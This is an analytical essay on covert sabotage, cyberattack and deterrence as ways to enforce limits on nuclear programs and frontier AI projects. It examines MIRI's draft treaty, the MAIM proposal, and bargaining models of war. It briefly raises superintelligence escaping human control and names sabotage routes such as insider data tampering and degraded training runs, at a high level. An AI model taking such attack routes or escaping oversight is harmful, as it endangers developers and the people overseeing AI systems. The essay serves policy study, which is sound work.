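# Covert sabotage and cyberattack as enforcement against weapons and AI programs

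## What covert sabotage is and what enforcing a limit on AI would require

Covert sabotage is deliberate damage that one state does to another's equipment, software, supplies or people while hiding its role. Governments have long used it against weapons programs, chiefly nuclear ones. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic work, American cyber sabotage in North Korea, and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program. The best known of the attacks on Iran used Stuxnet, malware that wrecked uranium centrifuges. Some writers on AI policy now propose similar methods against projects to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

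### The holdout problem

Suppose most states accept a limit on a weapon, or on how far anyone may develop AI, and one state, the holdout, refuses or secretly cheats. The others can try to persuade it, sanction it, sabotage its program, attack it openly, or live with the result. Nuclear history has examples of all five. Years of sanctions and talks preceded the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its arsenal despite UN sanctions, and other states have so far lived with that.

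For AI, the most detailed plan for dealing with a holdout is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development because it expects superintelligence to escape human control. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

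Under the draft, states answer a suspected violation with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, a member may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force. The member must also publish a statement, when it acts or "as soon as security permits", that names the targets and the conditions for stopping, so any sabotage under the treaty would stay secret only temporarily. The members also promise one another not to treat such measures as aggression, but a holdout under attack never signed the treaty and so has made no such promise.

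Strategists rank hostile acts from mild to severe on an escalation ladder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out one for attacks on AI projects, which rises from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, missile strikes on data centers, and finally wider war. Covert sabotage is attractive because it can do more than sanctions while stopping short of open attack, provided the target does not escalate in response.

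### Hiding the act and hiding the sponsor

American law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the intention is that the American role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly" (DeVine 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). The sponsor means to stay hidden or to be able to deny responsibility, even if everyone notices the effects. A clandestine operation, in the Pentagon's usage, typically hides the activity itself, as when spies secretly tap a cable.

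A saboteur can hide the act, its sponsor or both. If engineers find that a batch of machines breaks down too often and blame the manufacturer, the saboteur has hidden the act. This gives the saboteur more time, because people do not look for a cause they do not suspect. If a bomb kills a scientist on the way to work, the attack is obvious, but its sponsor may stay hidden and so have some protection from reprisal.

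Deniability is a sponsor's ability to deny responsibility for an operation. In 1948 the US National Security Council called for operations to be planned so that, if they were exposed, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that such denials seldom convinced anyone. They point to the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and to the large paramilitary operations in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan. Soviet-bloc archives have since revealed that Soviet intelligence knew of many "secret" Western operations. Cormac and Aldrich use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where the sponsor is apparent but does not admit its role. Implausible deniability can still be useful, because pressure often works only if the target knows who is applying it.

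Cormac and Aldrich's strongest cases are paramilitary operations, though, and armed forces are hard to hide. A doctored shipment of parts may be easier to keep secret. They also acknowledge that any historian's sample leaves out the operations that stayed wholly secret.

### Deterrence, compellence and preventive attack

Deterring a state means discouraging it from doing something it has not yet done. In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 MIRI essay, David Abecassis explains the two usual ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would probably stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens losses greater than the gains from the act, such as economic sanctions in response to military aggression. Both require a red line, an act that a state has said, or that others understand, will trigger a response. The deterring state must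 be able to see when someone crosses it, and the other side must believe that the deterring state has the means and the will to respond.

Compellence uses threats or harm to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing, as when sanctions pushed Iran to cut back its nuclear work. It is generally harder than deterrence because the target has to back down publicly, whereas a deterred state can claim it never meant to act. Companies in the United States and China already train frontier models, so a demand that they stop is compellence, even if the people making it call it deterrence. A demand that they never hand AI research over entirely to AI systems would be deterrence as long as nobody has done so.

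A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger when no assault by that rival is imminent, while a pre-emptive attack meets an assault that is about to come. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, an example of prevention. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and speak of "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence projects, arguing that the danger would arrive too fast to wait. By the ordinary definition, however, most strikes on an unfinished AI project would be preventive, and governments have a much harder time defending those as lawful.

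### Doing it and threatening it

Sabotage can help enforce a limit on AI in two ways, which writers often conflate. A state can secretly damage a program to delay it, or openly threaten damage in the hope of never having to carry it out. Barnett and Scher allow for both when they describe a world in which fear of sabotage keeps AI progress slow. In that world, states might actually sabotage one another's projects, or the threat alone might persuade them to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

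Secrecy helps a saboteur who wants to delay a program. A target that suspects nothing keeps buying from the same supplier, leaves the hole in its software open and may blame its own engineers. If it suspects sabotage but cannot prove who did it, its leaders have a weaker case for retaliating and can more easily justify holding back. AI projects offer good cover. Training is hard to predict even without interference, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so a saboteur could pass off the damage as bad luck.

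The same secrecy undermines deterrence. Suppose a program costs $10 billion and is worth $50 billion if it succeeds. A rival that can wreck it nine times in ten cuts its expected value to $5 billion, which is less than it costs, so a government that knew this would not start. But if the government thinks the rival's chance is only one in ten, it values the program at $45 billion and goes ahead, whatever the rival can really do. Because deterrence depends on the target's estimate, the rival has to reveal some of its abilities to raise that estimate, and a cyber weapon often stops working once the target knows how it gets in. A government that blames a failed training run on a bug also doesn't learn to fear sabotage from it.

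Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They also recommend attacks that leave few signs. These aims are compatible up to a point. Nuclear powers let everyone know that they have missile submarines but hide where the submarines are, and a state could likewise advertise its skill at sabotage but conceal its methods. However, a submarine's missiles still work after a rival learns about them, while a sabotage method may not. A state could also use implausible deniability, denying an attack publicly while letting the target understand who was responsible. This protects the sponsor to some degree, but the target then knows it was sabotaged and starts looking for the vulnerability.

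### What there is to sabotage

A frontier AI project needs specialized chips that do many simple calculations at once. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a leading developer uses many thousands. The chips sit in data centers, along with networking and cooling equipment. The largest data centers need around a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

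The developer carries out a training run on these chips. The model starts as a huge set of more or less random numbers, called weights. The chips feed it data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, over and over, for weeks or months. Engineers regularly save a copy, called a checkpoint, so they can resume from it after a crash instead of starting over. The finished weights are a computer file containing hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further.

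Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid new runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Sixteen H100 chips would need roughly two to four years to do that much work, and ten thousand would need a couple of days. A serious project therefore needs a large installation, which outsiders have some hope of finding. It needs relatively few people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

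Most of the history of sabotage concerns plants that enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. To raise that share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tubes that spin at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute and push the heavier atoms outward. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects many of them in cascades, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons need about 90 percent. Most of the work comes in the early stages, so a plant that has reached 20 percent has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work of getting to weapons grade.

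| | Enrichment program | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Centrifuges | AI chips |
| How they work together | In cascades | In data centers |
| Sign of progress | Enrichment level and quantity, which inspectors can measure | The model's abilities, which its own developers find hard to predict |
| What survives a breakdown | Uranium already enriched | Checkpoints |
| Product | Weapons-grade uranium | Model weights |
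| Peaceful use of the machines | Mainly reactor fuel | Almost any AI service |

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. The comparison works well for catching smugglers. For sabotage, a chip is more like a centrifuge, because it makes the product, and destroying it doesn't affect what the program has already made. An AI project's product is a file, which, unlike uranium, staff can copy and store elsewhere.

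The effort it takes to enrich a kilogram of uranium to 90 percent is a matter of physics and doesn't change from year to year, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A project that lost a year to sabotage could then do the same job with a third of the chips, as long as research continued somewhere and the project could learn of it. This is one reason the treaty they propose would restrict research as well as chips.

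Some people see secret sabotage as a less risky way than bombing to hold back a state that refuses to accept limits. Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to keep great powers from racing to superintelligence. Skeptics of both think that sabotage causes too little delay, that the threats will not be believable, and that either approach could lead to war. The three groups disagree largely about how much delay sabotage achieves, how often its victims retaliate, whether a state can tell what a rival's AI project is doing, and how quickly such a project recovers from an attack.

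## The case for secret sabotage as an alternative to war

Governments sometimes bomb weapons programs that they cannot stop by other means. Supporters of secret sabotage argue that it can remove the reason to bomb by slowing a program enough that its rivals can safely wait. They often cite Stuxnet, which some of them credit with averting an Israeli strike on Iran. Their argument draws on the theory in political science that war is a failure of bargaining.

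### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides value, so some division of what they are fighting over would nearly always leave both better off than a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments fail to agree on such a division. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. A state may want to make a promise that everyone knows it will later have reason to break, and no higher authority can force it to keep that promise.

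A rising state can promise to treat its rival generously once it is stronger, but by then it will be able to demand more, and the rival will have to give way. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage, even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions. Fearon points out that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an invasion, to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

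German leaders in 1914, for example, feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose that war would destroy a fraction d of whatever two states are dividing, and that one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ. If both care almost as much about the future as about the present, the other state attacks when

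Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of 40 percentage points leads to war, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. A rise of 20 points does not, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A saboteur who cut the rise from 40 points to 20 would therefore prevent the war without stopping the program.

### Limited attacks as a substitute for war

The political scientist Peter Schram calls such limited attacks "hassling" and compares them to a steam valve. In his formal model (*Hassling*, 2021), a rising state and its rival cannot reach a peaceful bargain, and the rival can either go to war or use small attacks to weaken the rising state. Schram found that the small attacks can prevent the war and leave both states better off.

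In a simplified example, states A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A is stronger now, but B is growing stronger. If they fight this year, A has an 80 percent chance of winning, the winner takes the whole prize in both years, and each side loses 0.2 in the fighting. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole prize this year. Next year B will be strong enough to get 0.7 by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise to leave A more than 0.3.

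| What A does | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fights now | 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 | 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Waits | At most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | At least 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Sabotages B | At most 1 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 1.45 | At least 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

Without sabotage, A fights, because war gives it 1.4 and peace gives it 1.3. B would promise A 0.4 next year to prevent this, but A knows that B would break the promise. Suppose A can spend 0.05 on sabotage that weakens B, so that A's share next year is 0.5. A then gets 1.45 and no longer wants to fight. B also prefers this to war if the sabotage does it less than 0.3 of other damage. Both can gain because sabotage destroys much less than war.

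The result depends on how well the sabotage works. If it raises A's share next year to only 0.4, A gets 1.35 and still goes to war. The share has to reach 0.45 to prevent the war, so the sabotage must achieve at least three-quarters of what A planned.

Sabotage might also start a war. In this example, A would get 1.35 if the operation set off the same war that A would otherwise have begun, and 1.45 if it didn't. Sabotage is therefore better for A than immediate war as long as the chance of setting off a war is below one half.

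That tolerance makes sense only if A was going to fight anyway. Suppose war reduced A's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.2. Fighting would then be worth 1.2, less than waiting, so A would wait. Sabotage, at 1.45, would still be better than waiting, but it would no longer prevent a war, so any risk of escalation would be an added risk. The case for sabotage is therefore strongest against a holdout that other states would seriously consider bombing, and much weaker against a nuclear-armed great power, which they would probably not attack.

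Schram applied the model to Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Larger wars followed in Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022, so limited attacks may have postponed war there but did not prevent it. Syria is the clearest success, and Israel achieved it with an air raid, helped by a cyberattack on Syria's air defenses. Hassling includes open attacks as well as secret ones, so the model supports limited force in general rather than secret sabotage in particular.

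*Hassling as Money Burning*, a short note, gives a different explanation for why limited attacks prevent war. If low-level conflict would continue even after a large war, a state would gain less from winning and so have less reason to start one. This explanation fits a long border conflict better than a secret operation against a laboratory, where the saboteur wants to slow the program.

### How better sabotage can backfire

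Sabotage that helps in a crisis can cause problems earlier, when a rising state decides how much to build. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), a working paper later published in the *Journal of Politics* (2022), models this. The rising state, B, chooses the size of its buildup, and its rival, A, then accepts it, sabotages it or goes to war. B can see part of A's skill at sabotage, such as its past operations, but not the rest, such as an unused cyber weapon or A's willingness to use it. B therefore does not know how large a buildup A would tolerate before choosing war.

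A state that is good at sabotage tolerates a larger buildup by a rival, because it can easily undo much of it. In one of Schram's numerical examples, state B is building up and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival, A, is highly skilled at sabotage and a 20 percent chance that A is less skilled. Schram measures the buildup by how much it would add to B's chance of winning a later war if nobody interfered. At first, a less skilled A would go to war over any buildup above 0.625, and a highly skilled A over any above 0.675. Building up to 0.675 would gain B little and risk war, so B stops at 0.625 and nobody fights.

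Then A visibly improves, and the limits rise to 0.65 and 0.825. The gap between them is wide enough that B gambles and builds up to 0.825. The chance of war rises from zero to one in five. If A is highly skilled, it avoids war but puts almost twice as much into sabotage as before, 0.325 instead of 0.175. Its overall payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.40, so it would have done better not to improve.

Schram calls this emboldening. Better sabotage can also hurt A by making A predictable. If everyone knows that A is very good at sabotage, its hidden abilities matter less, and B can calculate how much it can safely build up. In a second example, nobody goes to war before or after the improvement, but B raises its buildup from 0.625 to 0.70, and a highly skilled A's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475. Schram proves that, in his model, emboldening and predictability are the only ways a visible improvement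 can leave some versions of A worse off and none better off.

Schram's main historical case is Iraq. In 1998, after Iraq turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he worried more about inspectors exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. One of his advisers had told him that the Americans preferred air strikes to sending troops. Iraq kept the inspectors out until late 2002, and the United States invaded in March 2003. Schram suggests that American skill at limited strikes had encouraged Saddam to risk keeping inspectors out. The evidence is consistent with this, but Saddam's fear of Iran might have been enough by itself to make him refuse inspections. As Schram acknowledges, nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had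 been worse at air strikes.

Some improvements avoid the problem. In the model, A never loses by improving abilities that B cannot see, which favors sabotaging in secret over threatening sabotage openly. Schram warns, however, that hidden abilities can leak, and each operation that the target traces to its sponsor adds to the sponsor's public record. Improving sabotage also does A no harm if it makes A better at fighting a war. And if A could reliably wreck a program with almost no loss to itself, B might not bother to start one.

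### How secrecy can limit a conflict

Schram's models explain why a limited attack can be better than a war. The argument for keeping the attack secret comes from Austin Carson, another political scientist. In *Secret Wars* (2018), he studies countries that covertly joined other countries' wars and argues that leaders hide such interventions largely to stop a limited war from growing.

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly combat missions and operate air defenses. American intelligence soon detected them, but the United States kept quiet. By Lawfare's account, the secret held until Washington declassified its intelligence files about half a century later. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down American planes, they might have demanded a response that neither government wanted. By staying silent, Washington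 also let Moscow know that it meant to keep the war limited.

If this reasoning applies to sabotage, the saboteur only has to leave the target's government able to hide the attack from its own public, even if that government knows what happened. A government can describe a failed training run as a technical problem, but it would struggle to explain away a burning data center. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria worked this way even though it involved bombs. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that it had lost a reactor and did not strike back.

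Carson's evidence is fairly strong for the wars he studied. In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews of Carson's book, John Schuessler reports that the theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. But those were interventions in other countries' wars, whereas a state that keeps quiet about sabotage is accepting damage to its own program. Carson also said in an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), that peacetime covert action often has other motives.

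Schuessler also thinks that major powers kept these wars secret because they could tolerate losing them. He would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. A government that expects superintelligence to determine who dominates the world may care about its AI project at least as much as those two countries care about Taiwan. If so, it might retaliate against sabotage even when its public knows nothing about it.

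Secrecy can also encourage more attacks, because a state takes less risk by attacking if it expects its rival to keep the secret. Carson describes this as a moral hazard. If the target retaliates openly, people in the saboteur's country who never heard about the sabotage will think their country was attacked unprovoked and may demand revenge. In a democracy, a leak could also damage the leader who approved the operation. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, notes that voters might feel the leader had evaded checks and balances, even if they would have supported the action.

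### What delay could achieve against an AI holdout

Suppose most states have accepted a limit on AI development and a holdout is working on a model that would exceed it. Sabotage might delay that model by a year. Whether the delay is worth the risk depends on how the holdout and the other states use that year.

Sabotage can help negotiations by delaying a program. Sanctions work slowly, as they did against Iran, and a delay gives them time to take effect. It also gives the holdout's leaders time to decide that a deal is better than repeated failures. They might also find it easier to give up a project that is going badly than one that is about to succeed.

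The delay could also give other states time to build a verification system, which would address the commitment problem directly. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. A holdout could do this by letting inspectors monitor its chips, but its rivals would be reassured only if the inspectors could detect cheating. Sabotage would keep the balance of power from shifting while states developed the tools to detect cheating and agreed on access for inspectors, after which inspections could replace sabotage.

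The delay could also help safety research. In Fearon's theory, the declining state fears that its rival will use its new power effectively, while MIRI fears that the rival will lose control of it. A holdout that shared MIRI's fear would presumably stop, so the two sides must disagree about the danger or about how much risk is acceptable. More time might let researchers find ways to control advanced AI systems, or produce evidence about the danger that the holdout would accept. If they learned nothing useful, the delay would only postpone the same crisis.

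A saboteur may not need to stop the project permanently. If one operation a year sets the project back by six months, two years of work take about four. If the sabotage stops working, the saboteur's government can still impose harsher sanctions or bomb the site, provided it finds out in time. This is an advantage over bombing first, since a government cannot undo a missile strike.

Repeated delay gets harder over time, though, because better methods keep reducing the computing power a project needs. If that need keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a holdout delayed by two years could do the same job with about a ninth as many chips, and a project that small would be easier to hide. Delay would probably keep working only if states also restricted AI research.

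The saboteur also has to know that the project exists, where it is and roughly how far it has come. In Schram's model everyone can see the rising state's buildup, but an AI project may have a secret second site. Successfully sabotaging the first site could then be worse than no sabotage, because the saboteur would think it had gained a year and might put off stronger action until too late.

Finally, the target has to tolerate the damage. In the worked example, B accepts sabotage because its only alternative is a war it would probably lose. A real holdout could retaliate with its own sabotage, move its project underground or work faster to finish before the next attack. It would also need reason to believe that the attacks would end if it complied, which is the commitment problem in reverse. A holdout can see when open bombing stops, but it cannot easily check that secret sabotage has stopped,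 and it might mistake an ordinary bug for another attack. Publishing the conditions for stopping, as MIRI's draft treaty requires, would help, but it would mean giving up secrecy.

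## The case for deterring an AI race by threatening sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival powers would warn one another that they will disable any AI project that could let its owner dominate everyone else. If the warnings worked, nobody would start such a project or have to sabotage one. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They meant it for nuclear-armed great powers, the states against which the case for secret sabotage is weakest.

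### Why a rival would sabotage the project

If only one state had superintelligence, its AI scientists and engineers would be better than any human, and it could use them to design weapons faster than other countries could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, but they worry more about the pace of invention than about any single weapon. At worst, the state might find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise not to use this power, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, for example. This is Fearon's commitment problem with an unusually large shift in power.

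Rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of its superintelligence, so they have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. If it seemed likely to go wrong, even the state's allies might want it stopped.

The United States and China seem to be only months apart in AI. This is one reason that critics such as Peter Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) doubt that either could get decisively ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think a small lead could become huge through an "intelligence recursion", fully automated research in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work. If this made research ten times faster, a country that started six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic describing similar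 possibilities, and argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

Such a project would be hard to hide or protect, at least for now. It would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". These weaknesses do not show how long a project would take to recover from an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any government bidding for dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and that a government expecting this would have little reason to try.

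The rival would still have to risk a war. In a simplified example, suppose a state expects to lose a share L of everything it values if its rival gets superintelligence first, and all of it in a nuclear war. Sabotage would stop the rival's project, but has a probability q of starting that war. Doing nothing leaves the state with 1 − L, and sabotage leaves it with 1 − q on average, so it should choose sabotage if

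q < L

A state that expected to lose 90 percent would accept almost a 90 percent risk of war, while one that expected to lose 10 percent would act only if the risk was below 10 percent. The threat is therefore believable only if the state making it is very afraid of what its rival is building.

A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of open war. In Powell's formula, a state never attacks if war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, even if it expects its chance of winning to fall from certainty to zero. Nuclear war would probably destroy more than that. Sabotage might avoid such destruction, so a state could find it worthwhile when war is not.

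### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that MAIM is the default and that governments should cultivate it. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls these claims descriptive and normative MAIM. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he notes that people responding to the proposal have sometimes confused the two. Someone could believe that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project and still think the sabotage would be a disaster.

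*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, says that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay by the same writers published in TIME the same month, instead states an expectation that MAIM "will become the default regime" as governments realize what is at stake. The paper's summary also changed. An early version, posted as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while a later version says that they "may threaten to sabotage" them. The change matters because deterrence would be failing if states regularly had to carry out the sabotage.

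Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will take the danger seriously, pointing out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They also assume that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. This makes it likely that both countries are preparing options for sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that their leaders would use them.

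Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied China's aims in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. If China's leaders don't expect AGI to transform the balance of power, they have little reason to risk a war over it. MAIM may therefore become the default if more of them come to expect such a shift, but it is hard to show that it is already the default.

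The argument that states should adopt Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't depend on the regime having arisen by itself. A government could try to build the regime by announcing its threats and agreeing to leave its own projects open to sabotage.

### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, because that is how a state learns what a rival is building and where to interfere. The next step is covert sabotage. The state might recruit or blackmail an insider to tamper with training data, or its hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Then come open cyberattacks, followed by missile strikes, which they think would probably be unnecessary. Near the top, states threaten things unrelated to AI.

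Delaney adds steps to the escalation ladder that make the danger clearer. They include repeated assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it. He expects China to start near the bottom, which would show it was serious while leaving time to negotiate.

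Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep a dispute from escalating by accident. Governments would tell one another which activities they would sabotage and how they might do so, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a wider war. The main red line they propose is fully automated AI research. Critics dispute whether outsiders could tell when a project crossed it.

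Another measure is to build large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people, and the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate. Delaney would also keep data centers away from important military and civilian infrastructure. Siting them this way would limit the damage if deterrence failed, but an attack that kills few people is also easier for a government to order.

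Governments would also agree not to harden their AI projects against sabotage. If a state began moving its largest AI data centers deep underground, rivals might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance and attack before it finished. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited missile defenses because a superpower that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

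Delaney writes that someone who prefers MAIM to a race would not want AI developers to reach security level 5, the top of a scale for how well a developer can keep out attackers, up to the most capable states. Weaker defenses would let rivals monitor a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks instead of missiles, but would also let them steal the model. Theft might steady the balance between two great powers by keeping either from getting far ahead, but criminals could use some of the same weaknesses.

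To avoid attacks on data centers that only run ordinary AI services, states would need a way to tell them from dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest devices that verify the location of chips, and AI-assisted inspections. An AI inspector could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing trade secrets or classified work. If such inspections became reliable, states would depend less on spies, whose mistakes could lead to an attack on the wrong target.

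The remaining measure is to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which threats might not deter. In TIME, MAIM's proponents suggested limiting what the most powerful chips are authorized to do and letting federal agencies shut down smuggling routes. If fewer groups owned large chip stockpiles, each state would also have fewer projects to watch.

In the same essay, they urge the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks to back up its threats. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles because missiles are more likely to start a war. But in Schram's model, a visible improvement in sabotage can embolden a rival to build more, so expanding that ability would not necessarily make the standoff safer.

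### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison is mainly a teaching aid and that MAIM works differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
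| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each country's population and industry | Each country's AI projects |
| Whom a state must identify | The attacker | The project to disable |
| How long it must last | As long as rivals have nuclear weapons | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, whereas nuclear powers rely on deterrence by punishment. MAIM doesn't require a force that could survive an attack and strike back, since the saboteur acts before the other side has attacked anyone. MAIM's proponents blurred this distinction in TIME when they wrote that a dangerous project "will provoke retaliation".

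For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM needs no public attribution. A government will be reluctant to spend billions of dollars on a project if it expects someone to wreck it, even if it can't predict who. This is right, at least about the decision to start a project.

Attribution matters more for another part of their argument, which is that early attacks should also serve as messages that a project has gone too far. If a developer's cooling system fails and its government can't tell whether Russia, China or a faulty pump is to blame, the government won't know whose objection to answer or what would satisfy them. The saboteur would therefore probably have to make its role obvious, even if it officially denied the attack.

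Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Those efforts show that a state may use force against a project before it produces a weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States was far stronger, so the example offers limited support for the claim that China would attack American data centers or that the United States would attack Chinese ones.

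### The race as the source of the danger

Many critics object that MAIM could lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing, and fears a sudden breakthrough, may attack too early or by mistake. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models. MAIM's thresholds and inspections are meant to reduce these risks.

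Hendrycks and Khoja's defense of the recommendation depends on the prediction that states would sabotage one another even without it. If states would instead mostly tolerate a rival's lead, persuading them to prepare and threaten attacks would add a risk.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of pursuing total dominance through superintelligence. In their view, that pursuit is the aggressive act, other countries could treat it as an act of war, and sabotage is a proportionate form of self-defense. Few people see AI development this way today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change, as it did about nuclear weapons. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

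Governments would probably disagree about who was pursuing dominance. An American official might see a fast-growing American project as insurance against China, while a Chinese official might see it as a bid to rule the world. Treating the pursuit of dominance as aggression could justify stopping a project that openly sought dominance, but it gives less guidance about a company that builds ever more capable systems for commercial reasons.

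MAIM might be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a state that presses on despite warnings and small attacks. It would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals had tied their worst threats to fully automated research. If it also rejected inspections and negotiations, other governments would have much clearer evidence of its intentions before considering harsher steps. Slowing the race and revealing a rival's intentions are more modest aims than preventing superintelligence, but they are also the most open to the charge of escalation, since the attacks have already begun.

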